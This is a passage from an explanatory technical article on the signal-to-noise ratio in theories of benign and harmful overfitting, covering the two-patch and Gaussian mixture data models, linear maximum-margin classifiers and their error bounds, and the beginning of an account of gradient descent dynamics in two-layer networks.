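# Signal-to-noise ratio in theories of when overparameterised networks learn features or memorise examples

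## The data model and the definition of the ratio

In deep learning theory, the signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of a pattern shared by every input in a class with the strength of the random variation specific to each input. Theorists use it to predict what a neural network will learn from its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the error on the training examples. Different settings of the weights can bring that error to zero, some by using the shared pattern and others by using whatever makes each example unique, which amounts to memorising the examples.

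A network trained to sort a few thousand photographs into cars and cats may respond to wheels and headlights, or it may have tied the label "car" to the particular gravel, cloud and camera grain in each car photograph. Training accuracy can be 100% either way, so the difference shows up only on new photographs. A network can also do both. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes an idealised task in which a network fits 90% of its training set through shared features and the other 10% through random noise in the individual inputs. Its accuracy is 100% on the training set and 90% on new data.

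In real photographs, nobody can say exactly which part of the input is pattern and which is noise. The theory therefore uses artificial data, in which the theorist specifies the pattern and the noise and can then track how much of each ends up in the weights.

### Fitting, overfitting and how to measure them

A training set consists of n examples, each an input x with a label y that is either +1 or −1. The network maps x to a number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. Training reduces the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), averaged over the n examples. This loss is small when f(x) has the right sign and a large magnitude. The test loss is the same average taken over fresh examples from the same source, and the test error is the share of fresh examples that the network misclassifies.

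A network can have a large test loss even if it classifies every input correctly. If f(x) = 0.01·y on every input, the test error is zero, but the loss is about 0.69, almost the same as that of a network that outputs zero. If a fraction p of labels are wrong and the network outputs the true sign with size M, its test error is p for any M, but its test loss is roughly pM, which grows without limit as M grows. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses data with wrong labels and therefore bounds the test error. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses data without wrong labels and bounds the test loss.

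A network interpolates its training data when it fits every label. In regression, this means f(x) = y on each training example; in classification, f(x) only needs the right sign. An overparameterised model is one that can fit any labelling of the training set. In most theorems on this subject, this ability comes from the dimension of the inputs rather than the number of weights. The inputs have far more coordinates, d, than there are training examples, n, so even a linear rule can fit every label. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) shows that, for Gaussian data of the kind described below, some linear rule fits all n labels with high probability once d exceeds n + 2.

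Large networks often do well on new data even when they fit noisy training data perfectly, contrary to what classical statistics led people to expect. Bartlett and colleagues named this benign overfitting in a 2020 analysis of linear regression. The Bayes error is the lowest test error that any classifier could reach, even with exact knowledge of the data distribution. When a classifier interpolates its training set, the overfitting is benign if its test error comes close to the Bayes error and harmful if its test error stays above the Bayes error by at least a constant.

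*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026) considers a sequence of learning problems in which n grows and the dimension, signal and noise may change with it. Overfitting is benign if the excess error (test error minus Bayes error) tends to zero in probability. It is harmful if, for some fixed positive numbers c and q, the excess error is at least c with probability at least q for all large n. A sequence can be neither benign nor harmful, for instance if the excess error is large only for every other n. The theorems about networks mostly give explicit bounds instead of limits. In the harmful case of Kou and colleagues, for example, the test error exceeds the Bayes error by at least 0.1.

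Harmful overfitting ranges from a slight loss of accuracy to random guessing. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, call overfitting "catastrophic" when the classifier does no better than a random label, and "tempered" when its error lies between that level and the Bayes error. They also give reason to think that tempered overfitting is the usual case. They trained a large image network to interpolation on CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled as animals or vehicles, after flipping a share of the training labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and settled above zero as the training set grew. Their limit keeps the input dimension d fixed while the number of training examples n increases, whereas almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks need d to be well above n (*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, 2026), so the experiment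 and the proofs do not contradict each other.

The theorems hold up to constants that nobody computes, which are hidden by standard notation. Writing a = O(b) means that a is at most some constant times b once the problem is large enough, a = Ω(b) means that a is at least some constant times b, and a = Θ(b) means both. A tilde, as in Õ or Ω̃, also hides powers of logarithms. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) has d = Ω̃(n²) as one of its conditions, meaning that d must be at least n² times an unstated constant and some logarithmic factors. For a thousand examples, that is a million coordinates times an unstated number. A quantity of order Θ(1) stays between two positive constants as the problem grows.

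### Two ways to build an input

Both standard data models use a fixed vector μ with d coordinates, called the signal. Inputs with label +1 share the feature μ, and inputs with label −1 share −μ. The signal strength is the length of μ, written ‖μ‖. Both models also contain a random vector ξ, the noise, which is independent of the label and has standard deviation σ_p in each coordinate. The models differ in how they combine the two vectors.

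In the two-patch model, each example consists of a signal patch and a noise patch, each with d coordinates. Cao, Chen and colleagues had images in mind, where only some regions relate to the object in the picture. A fair coin toss determines the label y. The signal patch equals y·μ, and the noise patch is Gaussian noise ξ with its component along μ removed, so that signal and noise are perpendicular.

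The model is paired with a small convolutional network. Each neuron takes the inner product of its weight vector w with each of the two patches, applies an activation function φ that sets negative values to zero, and adds the results, giving φ(⟨w, y·μ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩). The order of the patches does not matter, and signal and noise enter through separate terms.

Kou and colleagues relax the data model in two ways. They use ordinary Gaussian noise, which may overlap slightly with μ. They also flip each label with probability p < 1/2 after building the input, so the signal patch follows the true label but the label in the training set is sometimes the opposite one.

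The mixture model adds the signal and noise vectors to give a single input x = yμ + ξ with d coordinates, so the data form two clouds of points around μ and −μ. Much of the theory of linear classifiers uses this model. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, let the noise be stronger in some directions than in others. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, relax the assumptions on the noise much further and include label flips. The simplest version, with equally strong noise in every coordinate, is enough to define the ratio.

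The two models have different Bayes errors. In the mixture model the clouds overlap, and the best rule takes the sign of ⟨μ, x⟩. Multiplying that inner product by the true label gives ‖μ‖² plus a Gaussian term with standard deviation σ_p‖μ‖, so the rule fails with probability Φ(−‖μ‖/σ_p), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The error is 2.3% when ‖μ‖ = 2σ_p and about 3 in 10 million when ‖μ‖ = 5σ_p. In the two-patch model the same rule, applied to both patches and summed, never fails when signal and noise are perpendicular, so the Bayes error is zero, or p if labels are flipped with probability p.

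This difference affects what "overfitting" means. Cao, Gu and Belkin consider a model suitable for studying benign overfitting whenever its Bayes error is above zero, because a classifier must then depart from the best rule to fit every label. Cao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two-patch model without label flips has zero Bayes error, but argue that adding flips would not change their main message. The later theorem of Kou and colleagues includes them. Without flips, a network overfits only in the sense that it may use noise in the inputs to fit correct labels.

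### A classifier made of nothing but noise

The danger that the theory studies is easy to exhibit in the two-patch model. Let ξ₁, …, ξₙ be the noise vectors of the training examples, and build one weight vector from them alone:

w = y₁ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + y₂ξ₂/‖ξ₂‖² + … + yₙξₙ/‖ξₙ‖².

If we apply w to both patches of an input and add the results, the signal patch contributes nothing, because every noise vector is perpendicular to μ. On training example k, the noise patch contributes ⟨w, ξₖ⟩, which equals yₖ plus n − 1 cross terms, one for each of the other examples. Each cross term is the inner product of two independent noise vectors divided by a squared length.

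In high dimension the cross terms are tiny because independent random vectors are almost perpendicular. With σ_p = 1 and d = 10,000, a noise vector has squared length about 10,000, while the inner product of two different noise vectors is typically around 100, or 1% of that. Cao, Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every squared length is between 0.5 and 1.5 times σ_p²d, and no inner product exceeds a multiple of σ_p²√d that grows only with the logarithm of n. With n = 100 examples, the 99 cross terms have random signs and add up to about 0.1. The classifier's output on every training example is therefore within about 0.1 of the correct label, and training accuracy is 100%.

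On a new example, the output is ⟨w, ξ⟩, where ξ is a noise vector that was not used to build w. The output's typical size is √(n/d), again 0.1, and its sign is independent of the label, so the test error is one half. The same construction also fits labels chosen by coin toss.

The conclusion holds whenever d > n, although the simple formula requires d to be much larger than n. The perpendicular noise occupies d − 1 dimensions, so when d > n the n training noise vectors are linearly independent with probability one. Some linear combination w of them therefore satisfies ⟨w, ξₖ⟩ = yₖ exactly for every k, and its output on new inputs is just as uninformative as before.

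The weight vector μ/‖μ‖² uses the signal instead, and outputs y on every training example and every new one. It makes the same training predictions as the memorising classifier, so no statistic computed from the training labels and predictions can distinguish them. The theorems concern which of these solutions, or which blend of them, gradient descent reaches.

### Where the model came from, and what counts as learning a feature

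The two-patch model simplifies earlier constructions. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) wanted to explain why networks do better when training begins with large steps. Each of their inputs has two parts, one for a noisy pattern that is easy to fit but takes many examples to learn well, and one for a clean but more intricate pattern that a network can memorise from a few examples. When trained with small steps, their network memorises the clean pattern first and then learns the noisy one from only a fifth of the examples, whereas with large initial steps it learns the noisy pattern from four fifths of them.

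In that construction, many examples still share the memorisable part. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the network instead memorises the noise in individual inputs. They built the model to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) improves accuracy. Each class has two features, as a car has wheels and headlights, spread over many patches with Gaussian noise in each. Most examples show both features and some show only one. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to fit most of the training set. Examples that the network already fits well contribute almost nothing further to the gradient, so too few remain to teach it the second feature, and it fits the rest through their noise. Cao, Chen and colleagues reduced this to one feature and one patch of noise.

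Learning a feature has a technical contrast in this literature, the kernel regime. Under some starting conditions the weights of a very wide network barely move during training. The network's output is then close to its linear approximation around the starting weights W₀:

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩.

The gradient ∇f(W₀, x) depends only on the random starting weights and the input, so it provides a fixed set of features, and training just sets the weight on each one. In the regime that Cao, Chen and colleagues analyse, by contrast, the distance the weights move can grow as a power of the network's width. Individual weight vectors can then develop a large component along μ, which is feature learning, or along the noise vectors of particular training examples, which is memorisation.

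Some evidence suggests that ordinary networks belong on the feature-learning side. Allen-Zhu and Li trained single models to reproduce the averaged output of an ensemble, a procedure called distillation, and checked how much of the ensemble's gain survived on CIFAR-10. All six ordinary networks they tested kept more than half of it. Seven of nine kernel models ended up worse than the best single model they had started from. If training merely reweighted fixed features, the ordinary networks should have behaved more like the kernel models. This evidence comes from image classifiers of 2020 and does not show that their features resemble the single vector μ.

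### The ratio

The noise vector ξ has d coordinates, each with variance σ_p², so its squared length is about σ_p²d and its length about σ_p√d. The approximation is good in high dimension: for d = 10,000 the squared length fluctuates by about 1.4% from one draw to the next. Cao, Chen and colleagues accordingly define

SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d),

the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise. Huang and colleagues use the same definition. With σ_p = 1, d = 10,000 and a signal of length 5, the ratio is 0.05. Values this far below one are normal in the theory and do not by themselves make a problem hard.

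If every input is multiplied by ten, say by changing the units in which a camera records brightness, both ‖μ‖ and σ_p grow tenfold and the ratio does not change. This is as it should be, since the pictures contain the same information as before. The training steps must be a hundred times smaller, however, because the largest step size that Cao, Chen and colleagues allow shrinks with the square of the input scale.

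Now suppose we keep the units and quadruple d by appending coordinates that contain only noise, with the same σ_p. (In the two-patch model, the signal patch gets zeros in the new positions.) The signal keeps its length and the noise vectors become twice as long, so the ratio halves. The best classifier's error does not change, because the classifier takes the inner product with μ, which is zero in all the new coordinates.

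The ratio therefore does not measure how hard the task is for somebody who already knows μ. It bears on training, where μ is unknown and the noise vectors offer another way to fit the labels. Padding strengthens that other way, because a longer noise vector produces a larger change in a neuron's output for the same relative change in its weights. It also makes different noise vectors more nearly perpendicular, so that a network can store one example with less disturbance to the others. For d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 5, the effect of padding is this:

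| Quantity | Formula | d = 10,000 | d = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Typical length of a noise vector | σ_p√d | 100 | 200 |
| Typical overlap of two noise vectors, relative to squared length | 1/√d | 1% | 0.5% |
| Signal over noise per coordinate | ‖μ‖/σ_p | 5 | 5 |
| Bayes error in the mixture model | Φ(−‖μ‖/σ_p) | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |

In real images μ is unknown, so nobody can calculate the ratio from a data set. Experimenters vary it indirectly. Huang and colleagues add increasingly strong noise to the high-frequency components (the fine detail) of CIFAR-10 photographs and treat more noise as a lower ratio. This ranks the data sets by ratio but gives no number to compare with a theorem.

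### Other quantities with similar names

The signal over the noise per coordinate, ‖μ‖/σ_p, is also in the table and is the quantity most easily confused with SNR. It equals SNR times √d, determines the Bayes error of the mixture model, and does not change with padding. Some papers define SNR as its square. Wang and Thrampoulidis use ‖μ‖⁴/(μᵀΣμ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which reduces to ‖μ‖²/σ_p² when the noise is equal in every coordinate. Before padding, the data set in the table has an SNR of 0.05 if SNR is defined as ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d) and 25 if it is defined as ‖μ‖²/σ_p². Padding lowers the first value to 0.025 and leaves the second at 25. A phrase such as "the low-SNR regime" is therefore ambiguous without the formula for SNR.

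Wang and Thrampoulidis derive their version of the ratio from regression, where the usual ratio divides the variance that the inputs explain by the remaining variance. Taking the inner product of x = yμ + ξ with μ gives a signal part, y‖μ‖², and a noise part, ⟨μ, ξ⟩. When both labels are equally likely, the signal part has variance ‖μ‖⁴ and the noise part has variance σ_p²‖μ‖², so the ratio is ‖μ‖²/σ_p². It describes the problem along μ, the only direction that matters to a classifier designed with knowledge of μ.

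The label-noise rate p does not affect the ratio, because flipping labels does not change μ, σ_p or d. Hashimoto and colleagues call a model "noisy" when p is above zero and "noiseless" when it is zero, however large ξ may be, so the terms are easy to misread. Label noise and the noise vectors do interact in training. In the two-patch model, all examples with the same true label have identical signal patches, so the signal contributes the same amount to the network's output on each of them. If that contribution fits the correctly labelled examples, it pushes the output on the flipped ones away from their assigned labels, and the network can fit those only through their own noise vectors. A network that interpolates flipped labels therefore has to memorise some noise, however strong the signal is.

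The regression ratio also does not determine whether an interpolating classifier comes close to the Bayes error, as Liu and Xia prove. In their model, the label is the sign of a hidden score, part of which the inputs predict and the rest of which is random. The Bayes error depends only on the ratio of the two parts' variances, and is 25% when the variances are equal. Their proof uses a refined form of the padding experiment that joins two blocks of input coordinates. Each block alone gives benign overfitting in their construction, but in simulations the classifier trained on both has an error about 40 percentage points above the Bayes error.

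They propose instead to compute the ratio after training, from the fitted classifier, as the squared strength of the signal that remains in its output divided by the variance that the irrelevant directions add. For the mixture model with equal noise in every coordinate, a linear classifier with weight vector w has the effective ratio ⟨w, μ⟩²/(σ_p²‖w‖²). If ⟨w, μ⟩ is not negative, its test error on correctly labelled data is Φ of minus the square root of this ratio. The ratio is largest when w points along μ, where it equals ‖μ‖²/σ_p². It is smallest when w is perpendicular to μ, as for the noise-only classifier, where it is zero and the test error is one half. A trained classifier lies between these extremes, at a point that depends jointly on SNR, n and d.

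## Linear classifiers and the origin of the threshold

The simplest way to train a classifier on the mixture model x = yμ + ξ is to multiply each training input by its label and average the results. The average contains the signal and some of the training noise, and we can calculate how much each contributes to the output on a new input. The same calculation gives, up to constants, the test error of the linear classifier trained by gradient descent.

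### Averaging the training examples

Multiplying an input by its label turns yμ + ξ into μ + yξ. The signal then has the same sign in every example, while the noise still points in a random direction. The average over the training set is

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n = μ + ζ, where ζ = (y₁ξ₁ + … + yₙξₙ)/n.

The vector ζ is the noise that the classifier has stored. Averaging n independent noise vectors divides the standard deviation of each coordinate by √n, so ζ has length about σ_p√(d/n). For σ_p = 1, n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖ = 10, the signal part of w has length 10 and the noise part has length about 100.

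On a new input x = yμ + ξ, the classifier is right when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. This number equals

‖μ‖² + ⟨ζ, μ⟩ + y⟨μ, ξ⟩ + y⟨ζ, ξ⟩.

The first term is the inner product of the signal in the weights and the signal in the input. The second is the same for every new input and smaller than the third by a factor of √n, so we can drop it. The third is the input's noise along μ, which sets the Bayes error and has standard deviation σ_p‖μ‖. The fourth is the inner product of the noise stored in the weights and the noise in the new input, and its standard deviation is σ_p‖ζ‖, or about σ_p²√(d/n).

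The two random terms are almost uncorrelated, so their variances add. The squared ratio of the signal term to the spread is therefore

R = n‖μ‖⁴/(nσ_p²‖μ‖² + σ_p⁴d),

and the test error is about Φ(−√R). R is the effective ratio that Liu and Xia compute from a fitted classifier, worked out in advance for this particular one.

In the example with ‖μ‖ = 10, the signal term is 100, the input's own noise adds a spread of 10, and the stored noise adds a spread of 100. R is 0.99, and the classifier mislabels 16% of new inputs. Practically all of this error comes from stored noise, because a classifier with w = μ would have only the spread of 10 and would mislabel about one input in 10²³. If ‖μ‖ rises to 30, the signal term becomes 900 but the spread from stored noise stays at 100, so R rises to 74 and errors become extremely rare.

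### What the two products measure

Dividing the numerator and denominator of R by σ_p⁴d puts the formula in terms of SNR:

R = n·d·SNR⁴/(1 + n·SNR²).

The product n·SNR² is the ratio of signal to noise in the averaging classifier's output on its own training examples. On training example k, the output times the label is about ‖μ‖² + ‖ξₖ‖²/n, because ξₖ is one of the n noise vectors averaged in w. All n examples contribute to the signal term, but only example k contributes to the noise term, so their ratio is n‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d), or n·SNR². With ‖μ‖ = 10 the two terms are 100 and 10,000, so the classifier fits its training labels almost entirely through memorised noise. The remaining cross terms have a spread of only about 100, so it fits every label, including any that are wrong.

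On a new input, the stored noise contributes only a random number, here of size 100, as it did in the noise-only classifier, while the signal still contributes ‖μ‖². The product n·d·SNR⁴ is the square of the signal's contribution divided by the variance of the stored noise's contribution. It contains ‖μ‖⁴ because the signal enters the output through both the weights and the input, giving ‖μ‖², which is then squared.

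The product n·d·SNR⁴ reaches one when ‖μ‖ = σ_p(d/n)^(1/4), and n·SNR² reaches one only when ‖μ‖ = σ_p(d/n)^(1/2). In the example, these lengths are 10 and 100. When ‖μ‖ is between them, the weight vector is mostly noise but the classifier is still accurate, which is the simplest form of benign overfitting. The table gives R for several cases with σ_p = 1 and d = 1,000,000.

| ‖μ‖ | n | SNR | n·SNR² | n·d·SNR⁴ | R | Test error |
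|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 81 | 74 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 50 | about 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 91 | about 8 × 10⁻²² |

Tripling the signal multiplies n·d·SNR⁴ by 81, although SNR is still only 0.03. The benefit of more examples depends on n·SNR². While n·SNR² is below one, R grows almost in proportion to n, because each additional example dilutes the stored noise. Once n·SNR² is well above one, R levels off at its largest possible value, ‖μ‖²/σ_p², which is 100 here. The overlap between the two classes then limits accuracy, and more examples cannot reduce that overlap.

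For a given ‖μ‖/σ_p, R depends on n and d only through d/n. Padding the inputs with pure noise until d is four times as large raises the error only because the training set is finite, and four times as many examples restore the original error.

### The maximum-margin classifier

On data like these, gradient descent arrives at nearly the same weights as averaging the examples. When some linear rule fits every label, gradient descent can always lower the logistic loss further by making w longer, so the length of w grows without limit. The loss on an example shrinks exponentially as its output grows, so the examples with the smallest outputs soon dominate the gradient. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for small enough steps, the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest w that satisfies yₖ⟨w, xₖ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example. Only the direction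 affects the predicted labels, so a bound on the test error of this classifier also applies to the limit of gradient descent.

We can find the maximum-margin classifier by hand if we pretend that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to each other and to μ, each with squared length σ_p²d. Let a = ⟨w, μ⟩ be the part of every output that comes from the signal. Each example's own noise must then supply the remaining 1 − a. Obtaining a from the signal adds a²/‖μ‖² to the squared length of w, and obtaining 1 − a from one noise vector adds (1 − a)²/(σ_p²d). The total to minimise is

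‖w‖² = a²/‖μ‖² + n(1 − a)²/(σ_p²d).

The minimum is at a = n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²). The signal supplies 1% of the output on each training example when n·SNR² = 0.01, and half when n·SNR² = 1. A single signal component in w serves all n examples, while each noise vector serves only one, so the signal's share depends on how n‖μ‖² compares with σ_p²d. The resulting w is an exact multiple of the average computed above and has the same R. Hashimoto and colleagues derive this formula geometrically, by writing a suitably rescaled w as the sum of μ and the point closest to the origin on a plane through the label-adjusted noise vectors.

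Actual noise vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so a proof has to show that their small overlaps do not change the conclusion reached for exactly perpendicular vectors. Successive theorems differ in how much looser their bounds become as a result.

### Bounds for real noise

An early result for this classifier is due to Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. The noise in their model has independent coordinates, up to a rotation, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and an adversary may corrupt a small fraction p of the labels. With σ_p = 1, they prove that with high probability the test error of the maximum-margin classifier is at most

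p + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d)

for some constant c. They assume that d is at least a large constant times n‖μ‖², which confines the result to small n·SNR². They also require d to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor.

Mislabelled examples are the main obstacle in the proof because, under a convex loss such as the logistic loss, a badly misclassified example can move the weights far in the wrong direction. Chatterji and Long rule this out by showing that in high dimension the losses of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other. The coordinates that carry no signal are useful here because the classifier can fit a wrong label through them without losing much accuracy on new inputs.

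Too many such coordinates still raise test error. In a simulation with 100 examples, Chatterji and Long made 100 binary coordinates agree with the true label 70% of the time, set the others uniformly at random, and flipped 5% of the labels. Training error was zero in every run, but test error first fell and then rose as they increased d from 100 to 3,000. The formula for R accounts for the rise but does not apply to the initial fall, which occurs near d = n, where the noise vectors are far from perpendicular.

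The exponent ‖μ‖⁴/d has the right power of the signal but lacks the factor n. In the worked example with ‖μ‖ = 30 it is 0.81 where the averaging argument gives 74. Cao, Gu and Belkin close this gap for data without label flips. For equally strong noise in every coordinate and σ_p = 1, they bound the test error by

exp(−C′n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d)),

which is the exponential of −R times a constant. Their proof first shows that every training example satisfies its constraint with equality, yₖ⟨w, xₖ⟩ = 1. The maximum-margin classifier is then the shortest solution of a system of linear equations, for which an explicit formula exists.

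The result requires ‖μ‖ to exceed a constant and d to exceed a constant times both n² and n√(log n)·‖μ‖. For n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, with all constants set to one, the signal can have a length of up to about 4,700, compared with 100 under Chatterji and Long's assumption. The result therefore covers both sides of n·SNR² = 1.

For Gaussian noise, Cao, Gu and Belkin also prove lower bounds with the same exponents as the upper bound, so a better analysis could not lower the threshold. One lower bound covers the case in which the stored noise dominates the denominator, and the other covers the case in which the class overlap does. While n·SNR² is small, the maximum-margin classifier therefore cannot reach a small test error unless n·d·SNR⁴ is large. Chatterji and Long cite a 2009 result by Jin in which other methods face a similar limit when the number of examples is fixed and the inputs have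 a few weakly informative coordinates of equal strength. In that setting, learning is impossible if the number of informative coordinates grows no faster than √d, which keeps ‖μ‖⁴/d bounded.

### Noise that is stronger in some directions

Measured data rarely have equal noise in every direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances of the noise along its principal directions, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ. We can repeat the averaging calculation with two changes. The input's own noise along μ now has variance μᵀΣμ, and the overlap of stored and new noise has variance (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)/n. This gives

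R = n‖μ‖⁴/(n·μᵀΣμ + λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

Cao, Gu and Belkin prove a bound with this exponent, up to a constant and an additional term nλ₁² in the denominator. The sum of the squares of the λₖ harms test accuracy, but the sum of the λₖ themselves, which is the squared length of a noise vector, does not appear in the bound. The sum of the squares is much smaller when most of the directions are weak. Weak directions lengthen each noise vector and so help the classifier fit its training set, but the noise vectors of different examples overlap very little in them.

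Their main illustration sets λₖ = k^(−α) for some α between 0 and 1, with n fixed. For α below 1/2 the sum of squares grows like d^(1−2α), and ‖μ‖ must grow faster than d^(1/4−α/2) for the test error to vanish. At α = 1/2 the sum grows only like log d, so ‖μ‖ has to outgrow (log d)^(1/4). Above 1/2 the sum converges, and the required signal no longer depends on the dimension at all. For d = 1,000,000 and n = 100, the numbers are:

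| α | Sum of λₖ | Sum of λₖ² | ‖μ‖ at which the signal term equals the stored-noise spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 42,000 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 1/2 | 2,000 | 14 | 0.62 |
| 3/4 | 123 | 2.6 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, stored noise barely matters, and the ordinary overlap of the classes sets the limit. But the theorem does not cover the last row. It requires the sum of the λₖ to exceed a constant times n^(3/2)λ₁, which is 1,000 here, so that the noise vectors are long and nearly perpendicular. With α = 3/4 the sum is only 123, and d would have to be about four billion for it to reach 1,000. Fast decay therefore lowers the signal that the classifier needs but greatly raises the dimension that the theorem requires.

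The bound also depends on the direction of μ. It improves when μ lies along a principal direction with small variance, where the classes overlap less, and is weakest when μ lies along the direction of strongest noise.

### Flipped labels and the current map of regimes

Flipped labels alter the balance between signal and noise in a way that the hand calculation can follow. For a mislabelled example the signal contributes −a instead of a, so the example's own noise has to supply 1 + a. With a fraction p of flipped labels, the shortest w has

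a = (1 − 2p)·n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²).

As the signal grows, a approaches 1 − 2p and not 1. Pushing it higher would save memorisation on the correct examples but require more on the flipped ones. The squared length of w then settles near 4p(1 − p)n/(σ_p²d), all of it stored noise, and R cannot rise above

(1 − 2p)²/(4p(1 − p)) · d/n.

For p = 0.1, the ceiling is about 1.8·d/n however strong the signal is. With n = 100 and d = 10,000 the ceiling is 178, which is too high to matter, but it becomes restrictive when d is only a small multiple of n.

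Hashimoto and colleagues prove that real noise behaves in this way, and they give the most complete published account of the regimes. Earlier theorems with flipped labels covered only small n·SNR². *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) refers readers to Hashimoto and colleagues for a summary of proven results on interpolating classifiers. For noise with unit variance in every coordinate and d well above n², the regimes are as follows.

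| Signal strength | n·SNR² | Exponent of the error bound, correct labels | Exponent, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖μ‖ up to order (d/n)^(1/4) | small | bounded, so overfitting is harmful | bounded, so overfitting is harmful |
| between (d/n)^(1/4) and (d/n)^(1/2) | below 1 | n‖μ‖⁴/d | n‖μ‖⁴/d |
| above (d/n)^(1/2) | above 1 | ‖μ‖² | d/n |

With flipped labels, the exponent describes how far the test error exceeds p. Hashimoto and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for Gaussian noise, so the ceiling at d/n comes from the classifier rather than the proof.

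They also checked the map by simulation, setting ‖μ‖ = n^a and d = n^b and training by gradient descent until the direction of w stopped changing. For b = 1.2 and a = 0.2 (a strong signal), the test error fell faster with n when the labels were clean than when some were flipped, as the last row predicts. For a = 0.05, which is on the boundary of the harmful regime, overfitting was not benign. Their theorem requires d ≥ n², or b ≥ 2, so the map seems to hold more widely than they proved.

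The noise need not be close to Gaussian. Hashimoto and colleagues let the overall noise strength vary randomly between examples and require only slightly more than two finite moments per coordinate, so very large values may be fairly common as long as the variance exists. The proof relies on the noise vectors being nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ. In their simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the test error approached the label-noise rate when the coordinates had 2.1 finite moments, but not when they had 1.9.

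The separating plane in these theorems passes through the origin, which suits two classes of equal size centred at μ and −μ. Adding an adjustable constant to the classifier is equivalent to appending a coordinate equal to one to every input, which raises every inner product between inputs by one. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves that this does not change the threshold when the noise is equally strong in every direction. This is plausible in the worked example, where the inner products of different noise vectors are already around 1,000 in magnitude. For other covariances, the shared coordinate can make the conditions stricter, especially when labels are noisy.

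Classes of unequal size are harder to handle, because the best plane is then off-centre and the outputs of an interpolating classifier on its training data can't be used to work out how far to shift it. Bing and Wegkamp (2022), in *Interpolating Discriminant Functions in High-Dimensional Gaussian Latent Mixtures*, code the labels as 0 and 1 and show that the natural estimate of the shift is always −1/2, whatever the true value. The fitted outputs average exactly 0 in one class and 1 in the other, so the midpoint is 1/2, and the correction for class size is multiplied by zero. They instead estimate the shift from examples not used to train the classifier.

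Bing and Wegkamp also object that earlier theorems on interpolating classifiers show the error vanishing only when the classes move ever further apart. The formula for R shows the same when the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the Bayes error is 2.3%, so that ‖μ‖ = 2σ_p, then n·d·SNR⁴ is 16n/d, which tends to zero when d is much larger than n. Interpolation therefore cannot be benign in that model when the classes overlap this much. For more general Gaussian noise, Buna and colleagues prove that if the classes overlap by a fixed amount, every linear classifier that fits all its training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times n/d. When d is about n·log n, this bound is of order 1/log n, which only halves as n goes from a thousand to a million. Gradient descent that stops before it fits every label can avoid this limit.

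## How gradient descent comes to learn the signal or the noise first

When gradient descent trains a linear classifier, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, so we know the final direction without tracking each step. A neural network's training loss is not convex in its weights, and Cao, Chen and colleagues judged the corresponding results for networks too weak to show which solution gradient descent finds. They instead tracked how much signal and noise each neuron's weights contain after every training step. In their network, one of the two grows to full size while the other hardly changes. Which one grows depends on n·SNR^q, where q is an exponent in the activation function.

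### The network

The data follow the two-patch model without label flips. The network has two groups of m neurons, one for each label. The output of a group is

F(x) = (1/m) · Σ [φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩)],

where the sum runs over the weight vectors w of its m neurons. The network's output f(x) is the output of group +1 minus the output of group −1. Neurons in group +1 can therefore only raise f, and neurons in group −1 can only lower it.

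The activation function is φ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q greater than 2, whereas ordinary ReLU has q = 1. With q = 3, an inner product of 0.1 between a neuron's weights and a patch gives an output of 0.001, an inner product of 2 gives 8, and a negative one gives zero. The neuron therefore barely responds to a patch until its weights have a sizeable component along it.

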